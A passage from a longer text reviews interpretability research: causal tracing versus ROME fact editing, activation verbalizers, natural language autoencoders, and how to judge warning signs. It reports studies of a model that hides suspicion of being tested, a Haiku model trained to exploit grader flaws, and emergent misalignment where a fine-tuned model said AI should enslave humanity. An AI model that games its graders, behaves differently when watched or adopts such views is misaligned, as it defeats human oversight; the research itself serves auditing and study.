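A random-weights control can show that a method has found something the model learned, but not where in the model that knowledge is stored. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to locate simple facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They traced which activations carried a fact, edited the model's weights in the region the tracing identified, and took the success of the edits as confirmation that they had found the right place. Other researchers then found that the edits worked about as well in places the tracing had not identified.

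### Tracing one fact

The main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Each layer has attention, which copies information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately.

In causal tracing, a researcher runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the first run, the researcher saves all the activations. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" at the model's input, which largely obscures which landmark the prompt is about. In the third, the researcher keeps the noise but restores the saved activation at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carries information the answer depends on.

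Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give figures for a similar prompt. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. Suppose that restoring one activation raised it to 0.6. The tracing effect, as a fraction of the loss recovered, would be

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} \approx 0.65$$

Meng and colleagues found that, averaged across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. When they restored the MLPs and attention separately at that token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Restoring one layer's MLP had almost no effect, so they got these figures by restoring ten neighbouring layers at once. Tracing therefore pointed to a region of the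 model rather than a single layer.

They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

### Writing in a new fact

To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact by altering one matrix, $W$, in one MLP. ROME treats $W$ as a lookup table. Its input, the key $k$, identifies the subject, and its output, $Wk$, holds the information retrieved about that subject.

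To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages the keys from several texts that end in "Space Needle", which gives $k_*$. It then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" without much changing how it describes the Space Needle otherwise. Finally, it replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

where $C$ records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The keys of other subjects receive a share of the change that depends on how closely they resemble $k_*$.

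Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false facts. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, it was still more likely than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. ROME scored 89.2 on a combination of the three measures, and the best competing method scored 66.9.

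The team made these edits at layer 18, near the centre of the region that tracing had found. They also tried other layers and tokens. On average, edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name, and edits in the middle layers generalised best to new wordings. Editing attention in late layers made the model repeat the new sentence without applying the new fact more widely. The team concluded that they understood where and how the model stored facts.

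### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Average tracing effects and average editing success can peak in the same layers even if a fact's own trace doesn't predict where that fact is easiest to edit. Hase and colleagues therefore compared the two for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They traced each fact and then, in separate trials, edited it at nine layers. The traces of many facts peaked outside layers 4–9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT can edit successfully.

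Facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to overwrite there, as they should have been if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

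These percentages make the result look a little stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at the last layer. The results for reworded prompts are better evidence because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, leaving much more for tracing to explain. Adding the tracing effect raised the figure only to 30.3%.

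Hase and colleagues then made the editing task more like tracing. Instead of inserting a false answer, they tried erasing the correct one, strengthening it, or replacing it with the answer the model gave under noise. In the closest match, Fact Forcing, they kept the noise on the subject's name and edited the model to give the correct answer anyway. They tried each task with four editing methods. Tracing helped most when they used Fact Forcing and fine-tuned five layers, where it raised the explained variation from 63.4% to 66.6%. The main result also held on a second dataset, on GPT-2 XL, and for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

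### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

The formula for $W'$ suggests a simple explanation. The edit replaces whatever $W$ returned for the Space Needle with $v_*$, so it doesn't matter whether $W$ had returned anything about Seattle. The edit needs only a key that identifies the subject and a route from that layer to the answer, and many layers have both. The last layer has no such route, because no attention comes after it to carry $v_*$ from the subject's name to the end of the prompt.

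*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an intervention can even activate a pathway the model does not normally use. Suppose an MLP's activation is a pair of numbers, $(1, 0)$ for the Eiffel Tower and $(-1, 0)$ for the Colosseum. The rest of the model ignores the first number. A negative second number would push the answer towards Rome, but the second number is always zero, so this MLP has no influence on the answer.

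Suppose a researcher takes the Eiffel Tower's activation and changes only its position along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$, to match the Colosseum's. The result is $(0, -1)$, and the model answers "Rome". The first number differs between the landmarks, and the intervention turned that difference into a change in the second number, moving it to a value it never normally takes. The answer therefore makes it look as if the researcher has found where the model stores the location, when they have not. Replacing the whole activation with the Colosseum's, $(-1, 0)$, would not have changed the answer.

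Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that behaved like this. They also showed that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to this kind of intervention across a wide range of middle layers. This explains how ROME can succeed in a layer that does not store the fact, but it does not prove that every successful edit works this way.

Hase and colleagues therefore refuted the claim that tracing a fact shows which layer to edit, at least for the models and methods they tested. ROME's scores on its own tests still stand. Tracing also does measure which activations carry information that the answer depends on, and Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the importance of the last token of the subject's name. It is still unclear whether the model stores facts in the middle MLPs, because a successful edit is poor evidence either way.

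### What a student could have asked for

The warning sign was that the main validation experiment would probably have succeeded whether or not the claim was true. In GPT-J, ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. If we treat these scores as success rates, a successful edit at layer 6 multiplies the odds that the fact is stored there by at most $0.99 / 0.96 \approx 1.03$. That would raise a 50% probability to about 51%.

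Those scores came later, but a student could have worked out from the formula in the original paper that the edit does not require the old fact to be in $W$. The obvious experiment to ask for is editing layers that tracing did not pick out, and Meng and colleagues had already done this. *But is it really in Rome?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that their results show edits to early layers generalising too. But Meng and colleagues had averaged those results over facts, so the missing experiment was to compare layers for individual facts.

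A student could have designed a small version by taking some facts whose traces peak in an early layer and some whose traces peak in a later one, then editing both groups at both layers. If tracing is a guide to editing, edits to each group should work best at the layer where its traces peak. If the same layer works best for both groups, tracing doesn't help choose where to edit. The student could have started with the unusual cases in the original paper, such as the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, where the token that mattered was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric", although ROME edits at the last token of the name. The experiment would not have needed much compute, since Hase and colleagues took about twelve hours on one graphics card to trace their 652 facts and about eight to edit them with a single method.

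Another control is to edit random locations, but this can mislead if the edits are weak. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied an earlier claim that a model's truthfulness depends on 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up attention layers. With the original editing method, changing those 16 heads worked much better than changing 16 random ones, which seemed to support the claim. But that method used the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the edits, which may have favoured the chosen heads. When Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the attention layers throughout the model. They then tested 24 single heads and found that 5 of them were each enough on their own.

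### Replies and the state of model editing in 2026

Hase and colleagues thank Meng and Bau for discussing their conclusions. Bau returned to the subject a year later in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024), a study of a language model without MLPs or attention. The paper accepts in a footnote that the locations tracing finds are not necessarily the best ones to edit. Edits worked across a range of early and middle layers, as Hase and colleagues had found in other models. But location still mattered, since edits to two of the three matrices tested gave worse results after about layer 43, which agreed with the tracing results.

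*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) gives more reason to think that some kinds of localisation can help. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, editing the components that look up a fact made the old answer harder to recover, whether with a different prompt or by retraining, than editing components chosen for their effect on the output. The refutation therefore applies to causal tracing as a guide to editing, not to every way of finding where a model handles facts.

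Some researchers now use ROME without the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to moral judgements, applies ROME at a software toolkit's default layer. That makes sense if an edit's success depends on the layer chosen but not on the trace of the individual fact. Yet the paper describes ROME as identifying the layers responsible for recalling facts, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes it similarly.

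Critics have also questioned how much an edit changes. *But is it really in Rome?* reports that after an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model still named the Colosseum when a prompt about Rome's famous sights did not mention the tower. Meng and colleagues had listed this one-way effect as a limitation, and they discussed it in an interview after the critique's author raised it with them. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that common benchmarks contain too few negative cases, so an edit can score well by exploiting a shortcut. One of its remedies is to ask the edited model whether the new fact is true or false.

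*CRANE* (2026) found a similar gap in models that reason in words before answering questions about images. In one example, an edit was meant to make a model identify a photograph of the Central Library at UNAM, a Mexican university, as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit scored almost perfectly on the standard test, which supplies the words of the new answer and checks whether the model predicts each one in turn. But when the model wrote its own answer, it correctly identified the library in its reasoning and rejected the edited fact.

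## Describing a model's activations in words

The methods in the earlier cases produce a score, a feature or a layer, which a researcher then has to interpret. Several newer methods instead have a language model describe the activations in plain English. In 2025 critics showed that a model could do as well on some of the usual tests from the input text alone. In 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious method, and researchers still disagree about how far to trust it. This is the least settled of the five cases, so readers can practise judging it before the outcome is known.

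### Asking a language model about activations

These methods use two models. The target model reads a text while the researcher saves its activations. A verbalizer, usually a copy of the target, then receives the activations without the text and puts them into words.

Patchscopes, introduced in 2024, needs no training if the verbalizer, the model that describes the activation, is the same model that produced it. The researcher gives the verbalizer a prompt, such as an unfinished sentence about the name of a city, and inserts the saved activation at one point in it. The verbalizer then continues the text as though it had computed that activation itself.

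LatentQA adds training on a dataset that pairs activations with questions researchers can answer from the text. In one example, a user asks an assistant for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The verbalizer receives activations from the conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user, and learns to answer that the assistant presents such paradoxes.

Neither method guarantees a faithful description. Patchscopes has no training objective, and LatentQA rewards a correct answer however the verbalizer arrives at it. Suppose the activations encode only that a text mentions Japan, and the researcher asks about the country's currency. The verbalizer can answer "yen" from its own training, even if the target model represented nothing about money.

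### A baseline that reads the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this problem. They call information privileged if a researcher can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Their baseline gave the verbalizer's original model the input text and the question, but no activations.

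The comparison used six sets of questions from earlier evaluations of these methods, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. On Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and the LatentQA-trained verbalizer both averaged 0.64. Patchscopes averaged 0.38, even though it had one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer and was counted as correct if any attempt was right. On Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 0.68, LatentQA 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. On Llama, LatentQA did significantly better than the baseline on the two sets of questions about athletes, but not overall.

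Despite the tie, the verbalizer must have got at least the name of the country or athlete from the activations, because it never saw the text. But it may have got nothing else. To check whether that would be enough, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method also averaged 0.64 when the reconstruction used all the activations from one layer.

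These questions could not show whether the answers came from the target's knowledge or the verbalizer's, so the team invented people and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. In one version, each person's attributes fitted the stereotypes associated with their name, and the LatentQA verbalizer identified the country of origin 72% of the time. When the team shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target, accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned. In a third version with made-up names and attributes, both methods scored zero on every question.

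The zeros are hard to interpret. The team confirmed that the target had learned the facts, but a model can learn a fact without representing it at the layers tested, and the verbalizer would have had to produce invented words it had never seen. A reversed experiment is more convincing. The team taught the made-up facts to the verbalizer and gave it activations from a target that had never learned them. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but LatentQA scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Lucky guesses probably explain part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but even those guesses drew on what the verbalizer had learned and were presented as facts about the target.

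In a partial reply, *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained verbalizers on a broader mixture of tasks and tested them on an adapted version of the invented-people test. The verbalizers had not learned the biographies, but their accuracy on open models rose from about 5% to 14% with the full training mixture, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. They were apparently recovering some knowledge from the target's weights, though most of their answers were still wrong.

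*Current activation oracles are hard to use* then tested these verbalizers on identical words in different situations. A model worked on maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers selected neutral phrases from its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the verbalizer the activations from the same phrase in both situations. The verbalizer gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. However, when the researchers steered a model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the verbalizer detected the change before a reader of the output could.

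### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's method does without questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a verbalizer $V$ to describe a single activation $h$ in a few short paragraphs. A second model, the reconstructor $R$, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the following loss as small as possible on average:

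$$\|h - R(V(h))\|^2$$

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with English text in place of numbered features, so nobody has to label features afterwards. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

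The loss can be low even when the description is false. If the verbalizer calls every French text German and every German text French, the reconstructor can learn the swap, and the loss will be as low as with correct labels. Contrast-consistent search had the same weakness, since a probe for the letter z could achieve the lowest possible loss.

The descriptions therefore depend heavily on how training starts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses, before training the two together. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to this initial style. In some early runs without the guesses, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

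Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, but the description could still be wrong about what the activation does. They also object to the publicity. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", while the technical paper is much more careful.

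### How far the evidence meets the objection

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed on five tests, such as inferring a user's occupation, that descriptions became more informative during training. But they acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score well on all five. The tests measure progress in training but do not resolve the concern raised by Li and colleagues' baseline.

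The team also tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so a code in the exact wording is unlikely. These tests don't exclude the swapped languages, because a false description such as "this text is German" is still false after translation and equally useful to the reconstructor.

Many of the descriptions contain false claims about the input. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model judged about 64% of claims about the general theme to be correct, but only 24% of claims about details. The team recommends looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims were more often true. They could check this only for claims about the text, because nobody has ground truth for claims about what Claude believes.

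For those, the team relied partly on steering. They repeated Anthropic's earlier rhyming experiment on Opus 4.6, and the NLA's description again suggested that the model had planned the word "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" (and "carrots" to "cheese") in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to Claude's activations. About half the time, Claude then rhymed with "mouse" or "house". As with editing facts, the edit might have worked even if the original description had been wrong about "rabbit", because the edit itself introduced "mouse".

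A second steering experiment avoids part of this problem because the edit did not name the answer it produced. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions increased odd answers more than a random change to the activations did. Šekrst and Geld reply that Claude may have reacted to the added information as it would to a sentence in the prompt, which leaves open whether the original activation contained a belief about rewards.

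The team's most safety-relevant claim is that NLAs detect when Claude suspects a test without mentioning it. In 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions of Claude suspecting a test appeared in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never voiced suspicion. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions. It fell or stayed the same when the team made the tests more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered Claude towards or away from suspicion. Something in the activations clearly tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would produce the same results as a belief about being tested.

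Finally, the team built an auditing task around a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. The model's training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of those flaws. Automated auditors equipped with an NLA could uncover the cause of this behavior without access to the documents, and some of the NLA's descriptions named the study. But the team had built the verbalizer from the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information about the study. The result therefore cannot show that the target was representing the study when the NLA mentioned it. This is the ambiguity that Li and colleagues described, and it matters for the privileged-information question, though it may not matter to an auditor who only needs a useful clue.

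### Later tests

Secret-word experiments avoid that ambiguity. Researchers fine-tune a model to hint at a word without ever saying it, then read its activations with a verbalizer made for the original model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three models with different secrets processed the same text, and the verbalizer produced a different description for each. Because the text and the verbalizer were the same each time, neither could explain the differences. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested. NLAs can therefore convey some privileged information, at least when fine-tuning has made one concept unusually prominent.

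*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the starting guesses matter, using Qwen2.5-7B. When Claude ended every guess with a demand to destroy Carthage, training removed the sentence within 100 steps. When Claude made its guesses false on purpose, 99.3% of the finished natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) claims about the text were false. That NLA still explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the normal version. Even in the normal version, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

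The false guesses still usually included the correct last word of the text, which seems to account for much of the score. An NLA started with only the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67. The model was small and the team used a fifth of the usual training data, so these rates may not apply to Claude. But the experiment shows that an NLA can reconstruct activations well even when its descriptions are almost entirely false.

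Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give a baseline for the reconstruction score. They trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the raw text, with no description, and it explained 0.64 of the variance. An NLA that read the activations at 12 consecutive tokens explained about 0.8, so the raw text explained about 80% as much.

They also found evidence in favour of NLAs. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, or an essayist's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions than when it read the document. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the document alone, so the information was in the text, but Qwen3-8B could not report it. Whether the information counts as privileged therefore depends on which model reads the document.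 The result matters for auditing the most capable models, because no stronger model is available to read the text. However, Bazzani and Mossing's verbalizer was first trained on descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have trained it to include details that Qwen3-8B would normally leave out.

The least favourable result for practical use comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). Three of its four authors also worked on the NLA paper. The researchers collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and tested its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which edits would change a behaviour, using either the transcript alone or the transcript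 and an interpretability tool.

None of the three tools (NLAs, activation oracles and SAEs) improved its predictions. On 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, the NLA changed the score by −0.012 (chance is 0.5), which is indistinguishable from no effect. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. A tool might still help in the cases auditors care about most, where no simple edit of the prompt can reveal the cause.

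Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether NLAs are needed to suggest explanations. In the original paper, NLA descriptions had helped explain why an early Claude replied in Russian to an English prompt. Some training examples had paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Given only a description of the behaviour, two older Claude models named that cause within three guesses in 16 of 20 attempts. They did at least as well on three other case studies. The researchers who wrote these descriptions of behaviour knew the causes, so they may have unintentionally included hints.

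### Experiments that could decide the matter

It would be fairly easy to test the auditing result further. Researchers could build one verbalizer from the misaligned Haiku and another from the ordinary one, and have each describe the activations of both models. If the descriptions come from the activations, the fictional study should appear whenever the misaligned model is the target, whichever verbalizer is used. If they come from the verbalizer's own knowledge, the study should appear whenever the verbalizer built from the misaligned model is used, even when the target has never encountered the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, so using a verbalizer built from one model on the other should not spoil the comparison.

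The swimming-pool test would show whether NLAs capture more than nearby words. Someone who trusts NLAs should expect them to describe the same phrase differently depending on whether the problem is complete, while a sceptic should expect near-identical answers like those activation oracles gave. The researchers would need a linear probe to confirm that the activations differ in the relevant way before drawing a conclusion from identical answers.

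To test claims about beliefs, researchers could train several NLAs on one large model from different starting guesses, including some that attribute the wrong motives to it. The finished NLAs should agree about the model's motives if its activations determine those claims, but if each NLA still attributes the motives in its starting guess, the claims reflect the guesses. The results on Qwen2.5-7B favour the second outcome, but they concern claims about the text and a much smaller model.

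Steering experiments need a control too. A researcher could write a plausible description after reading only the prompt, make the same change from "reward" to "penalty", and build a steering vector from the edited text. Supporters of NLAs should expect the NLA's description to steer better. If the two steer equally well, successful steering is no evidence that the NLA's original description was right.

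Researchers could test the advantage on hidden attributes with a fairer version of Li and colleagues' baseline. They would train a copy of Qwen3-8B on the same Sonnet descriptions, but give it the text instead of the activations. If the NLA descriptions still led to better answers about age, period and native language, the activations would be contributing information that this copy could not get from the text. If the copy did just as well, the advantage would have come from training on Sonnet's descriptions, which taught the model what to look for.

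## Which warning signs were visible before the reversals

Researchers still disagree about natural language autoencoders (NLAs), but in the other four cases later work has refuted or narrowed the most widely repeated claims. Anyone who knows this can find reasons for doubt in the original papers. It is harder to show that people could see those reasons at the time, and harder still to show that the same reasons for doubt were absent from papers that held up.

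The table lists ten warning signs from the five cases, with the earliest known statement of each. The dates when opinion changed are rough because nobody polled the field.

| Case | Warning sign | What it took to see it | Earliest known statement | When opinion changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | A standard method, PCA, did nearly as well | Reading the paper | Burns and colleagues, December 2022, as good news; Emmons, 2023, as a doubt | During 2023 |
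| CCS | Untrained probes scored well on some easy datasets | A short experiment | Roger, March 2023 | During 2023 |
| CCS | The loss can be zero for any yes-no feature | Algebra for the simplest case, new theory for the general one | Huben, December 2022, a related doubt; Farquhar and colleagues, December 2023, with proofs | December 2023 |
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | No practical task on which an SAE beat a serious competitor | Reading the paper | Casper, May 2024 | Early 2025 |
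| Saliency maps | Some maps barely changed when the weights were random | A short experiment | Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | From 2018, with one finding in dispute since 2021 |
| SAE label scores | Random networks scored about as well as trained ones | A larger experiment | Heap and colleagues, January 2025 | During 2025 |
| The critique of those scores | The random networks' features mostly responded to single tokens | Reading the sample features | Bricken and colleagues, 2023, about an earlier random model | By 2026, when the critique had a narrower title |
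| Editing facts | An edit could succeed in a layer that did not store the fact | Algebra | Hase and colleagues, 2023, by experiment | From 2023, though some recent papers repeat the old claim |
| Activation verbalizers | No baseline that read only the text | Reading the evaluations, then a short experiment | Li and colleagues, 2025 | Still in dispute |
| NLAs | A false description can allow a good reconstruction | Algebra | Šekrst and Geld, 2026 | Still in dispute |

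For seven of the ten signs, a reader needed only the paper and perhaps some algebra to become suspicious. That count is probably too high, since a sign is easy to classify as visible once somebody has pointed to it. Statements dated before the later results are better evidence. Huben doubted CCS a year before the proofs, and Casper made predictions about SAEs eight months before the first large test against simpler methods.

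For most of the other signs, the earliest known statement comes from the people who ran the decisive experiment. They may have noticed the problem while reading, but no record shows that anyone did. The record of early doubts is also one-sided. Forums presumably contain many sceptical comments about results that held up, but people have little reason to remember them.

### Signs in the evidence and signs in the reception

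Every sign in the table concerns the evidence. There were also signs in how people received the papers, such as the retellings of CCS that left out the contrast pairs and the investment firm's claim that interpretability was close to solved.

Popular summaries of a paper help a student find the claim that most needs testing. The CCS paper and Anthropic's 2024 SAE paper both disclosed weaknesses that popular summaries left out, so a student who compared a summary with the paper would have noticed the omissions. Such omissions are a reason to doubt the summary, but a much weaker reason to doubt the paper, which may have been careful.

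Rapid convergence on one method, as happened with SAEs, is harder to interpret. Mistakes can last longer because fewer people are developing alternatives to serve as baselines. But popular methods also attract more critics, which can make popular work look less reliable than obscure work even when it isn't. Suppose 10% of papers are wrong in a group of 100 popular papers and a group of 100 obscure ones, and critics check 80% of the popular papers but only 5% of the obscure ones. On average, they will find 8 errors in the popular papers and 0.5 in the obscure ones, so popular papers will seem sixteen times as likely to fail. All five cases here involved popular methods, but that may only be because popular methods are more likely to be checked.

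### Why failures alone cannot validate a sign

A warning sign can be present in every failure and still be useless for predicting failure. Suppose a field has 100 well-known results, of which 30 were later reversed and 70 held up. Someone checks each one for two signs.

| Sign (invented numbers) | Among 30 reversed results | Among 70 that held up | Share reversed when the sign is present |
|---|---|---|---|
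| Rapid enthusiasm | 30 | 63 | 30 of 93, or 32% |
| No simple baseline | 24 | 14 | 24 of 38, or 63% |

Before looking for warning signs, a reader should give any of these results a 30% chance of reversal. If people were enthusiastic about the result, the chance is 32%, so enthusiasm tells the reader very little. If the paper has no simple baseline, the chance is 63%, compared with about 10% (6 in 62) if it has one.

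The general rule is Bayes' theorem, written with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{reversed} \mid \text{sign})}{P(\text{held up} \mid \text{sign})} = \frac{P(\text{reversed})}{P(\text{held up})} \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{reversed})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{held up})}$$

The last fraction measures how informative the sign is. It is 1.0/0.9, or about 1.1, for enthusiasm and 0.8/0.2, or 4, for the missing baseline. Only its numerator comes from the failures.

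A class that studied five typical failures from this field would find enthusiasm in all five and a missing baseline in four. Looking only at the failures, the students would conclude that enthusiasm is the better warning sign, even though it is almost worthless.

Nobody knows the numbers in the third column for alignment research, but the ratings in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* allow a rough limit on how informative one sign, overclaiming, can be. The paper's language-model annotators found it in 34% to 51% of claims, and a sign that common can't be very informative. Even if every reversed claim had been overstated, finding overclaiming would make a reversal at most about three times as likely (1/0.34), or about twice as likely if the higher figure is right. If one claim in ten is reversed, at least 70% of the overstated ones will not be.

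### Emergent misalignment, a surprising result that held up

One successful result can't fill in the missing column either, but it can show which signs a student should not treat as decisive. A good candidate is emergent misalignment, the 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that training a model to behave badly on one narrow task could make it behave badly much more widely.

In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a press summary in Japanese, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Its answers to philosophical questions included the view that AI should enslave humanity.

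A student who had learned warning signs from the five failures would have found several here. The claim was surprising, the examples were lurid, and the headline percentage depended on which questions the team had chosen. The behaviour had no accepted explanation, and Nature Asia's English summary still says it is unclear how it spreads from one task to another.

Other researchers nevertheless reproduced the effect. Chooi, Siwek and Wang's notes on a Harvard AI safety course describe how Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and with other kinds of training data, such as risky financial advice. The effect appeared even when the model was changed very little, using LoRA at its smallest setting. Students on the course replicated this work as homework before the first lecture. Dupre la Tour and Mossing debugged another example, a model that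 had learned to give inaccurate health information.

Later work has added detail without overturning the claim. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. They could predict how aligned a model's answers would be after the narrow training from its activations on the test questions beforehand. So part of the variation depends on the model before fine-tuning, and a figure such as 20% applies to a particular model and set of questions.

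Two features separate this result from most of the reversed ones. It included a comparison with the original model, which gave no misaligned answers. The claim also stayed close to what the researchers measured, since anyone can check whether a model gives disturbing answers by asking it questions. In the five cases, people inferred something they could not observe directly, such as a belief, a concept or where a model stores a fact, from a score that could have been high for other reasons. Betley and colleagues would have needed a different kind of evidence to claim that insecure code revealed GPT-4o's true goals.

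This distinction is plausible, but it comes from comparing five known failures with one known success, so it needs testing on results whose outcome is still unknown.

The Harvard course also provides a small example of how a control can change the reading of a positive result. Student Valerio Pepe asked whether good behaviour could spread in the same way as bad. Pepe had a model with 1 billion parameters answer bioethics questions under instructions to follow four ethical principles, then trained it on those answers. Its alignment score on environmental policy questions rose from 77.6 to 82.4, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

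In a separate experiment, Pepe trained the same model on its own answers to 6,000 ordinary prompts, with no ethical instructions. On the questions from the original emergent misalignment work, its alignment score rose from 76.6 to 87.9, more than twice the gain from bioethics. The ethical content may therefore have contributed little to the first improvement. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different test questions and different language models as judges. A fair comparison would also test the model trained on ordinary answers with the environmental questions.

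### How knowing the outcome changes judgement

Hindsight affects how people read evidence as well as how confident they are about it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975) reports experiments on this. Fischhoff gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, each with four possible outcomes. One group read only this material. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four received false information. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

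Students who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. For a Gurkha victory, the probability was 21.3% among students who did not know the outcome and 38.4% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. In all 24 comparisons of this kind across the events, students who had read that an outcome occurred gave it a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

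Fischhoff also asked students to rate the relevance of each fact in the description on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. It scored 5.78 among students who had read that the British won, 4.11 among those who had read that the Gurkhas won, and 4.28 among those who did not know the outcome. This is a problem for lists of warning signs, because knowing the outcome can change which facts seem relevant. In 2022 Burns and colleagues saw the PCA result as a sign that truth was easy to find, and someone told that CCS had become the standard lie detector might now cite the same result as an early sign of its promise.

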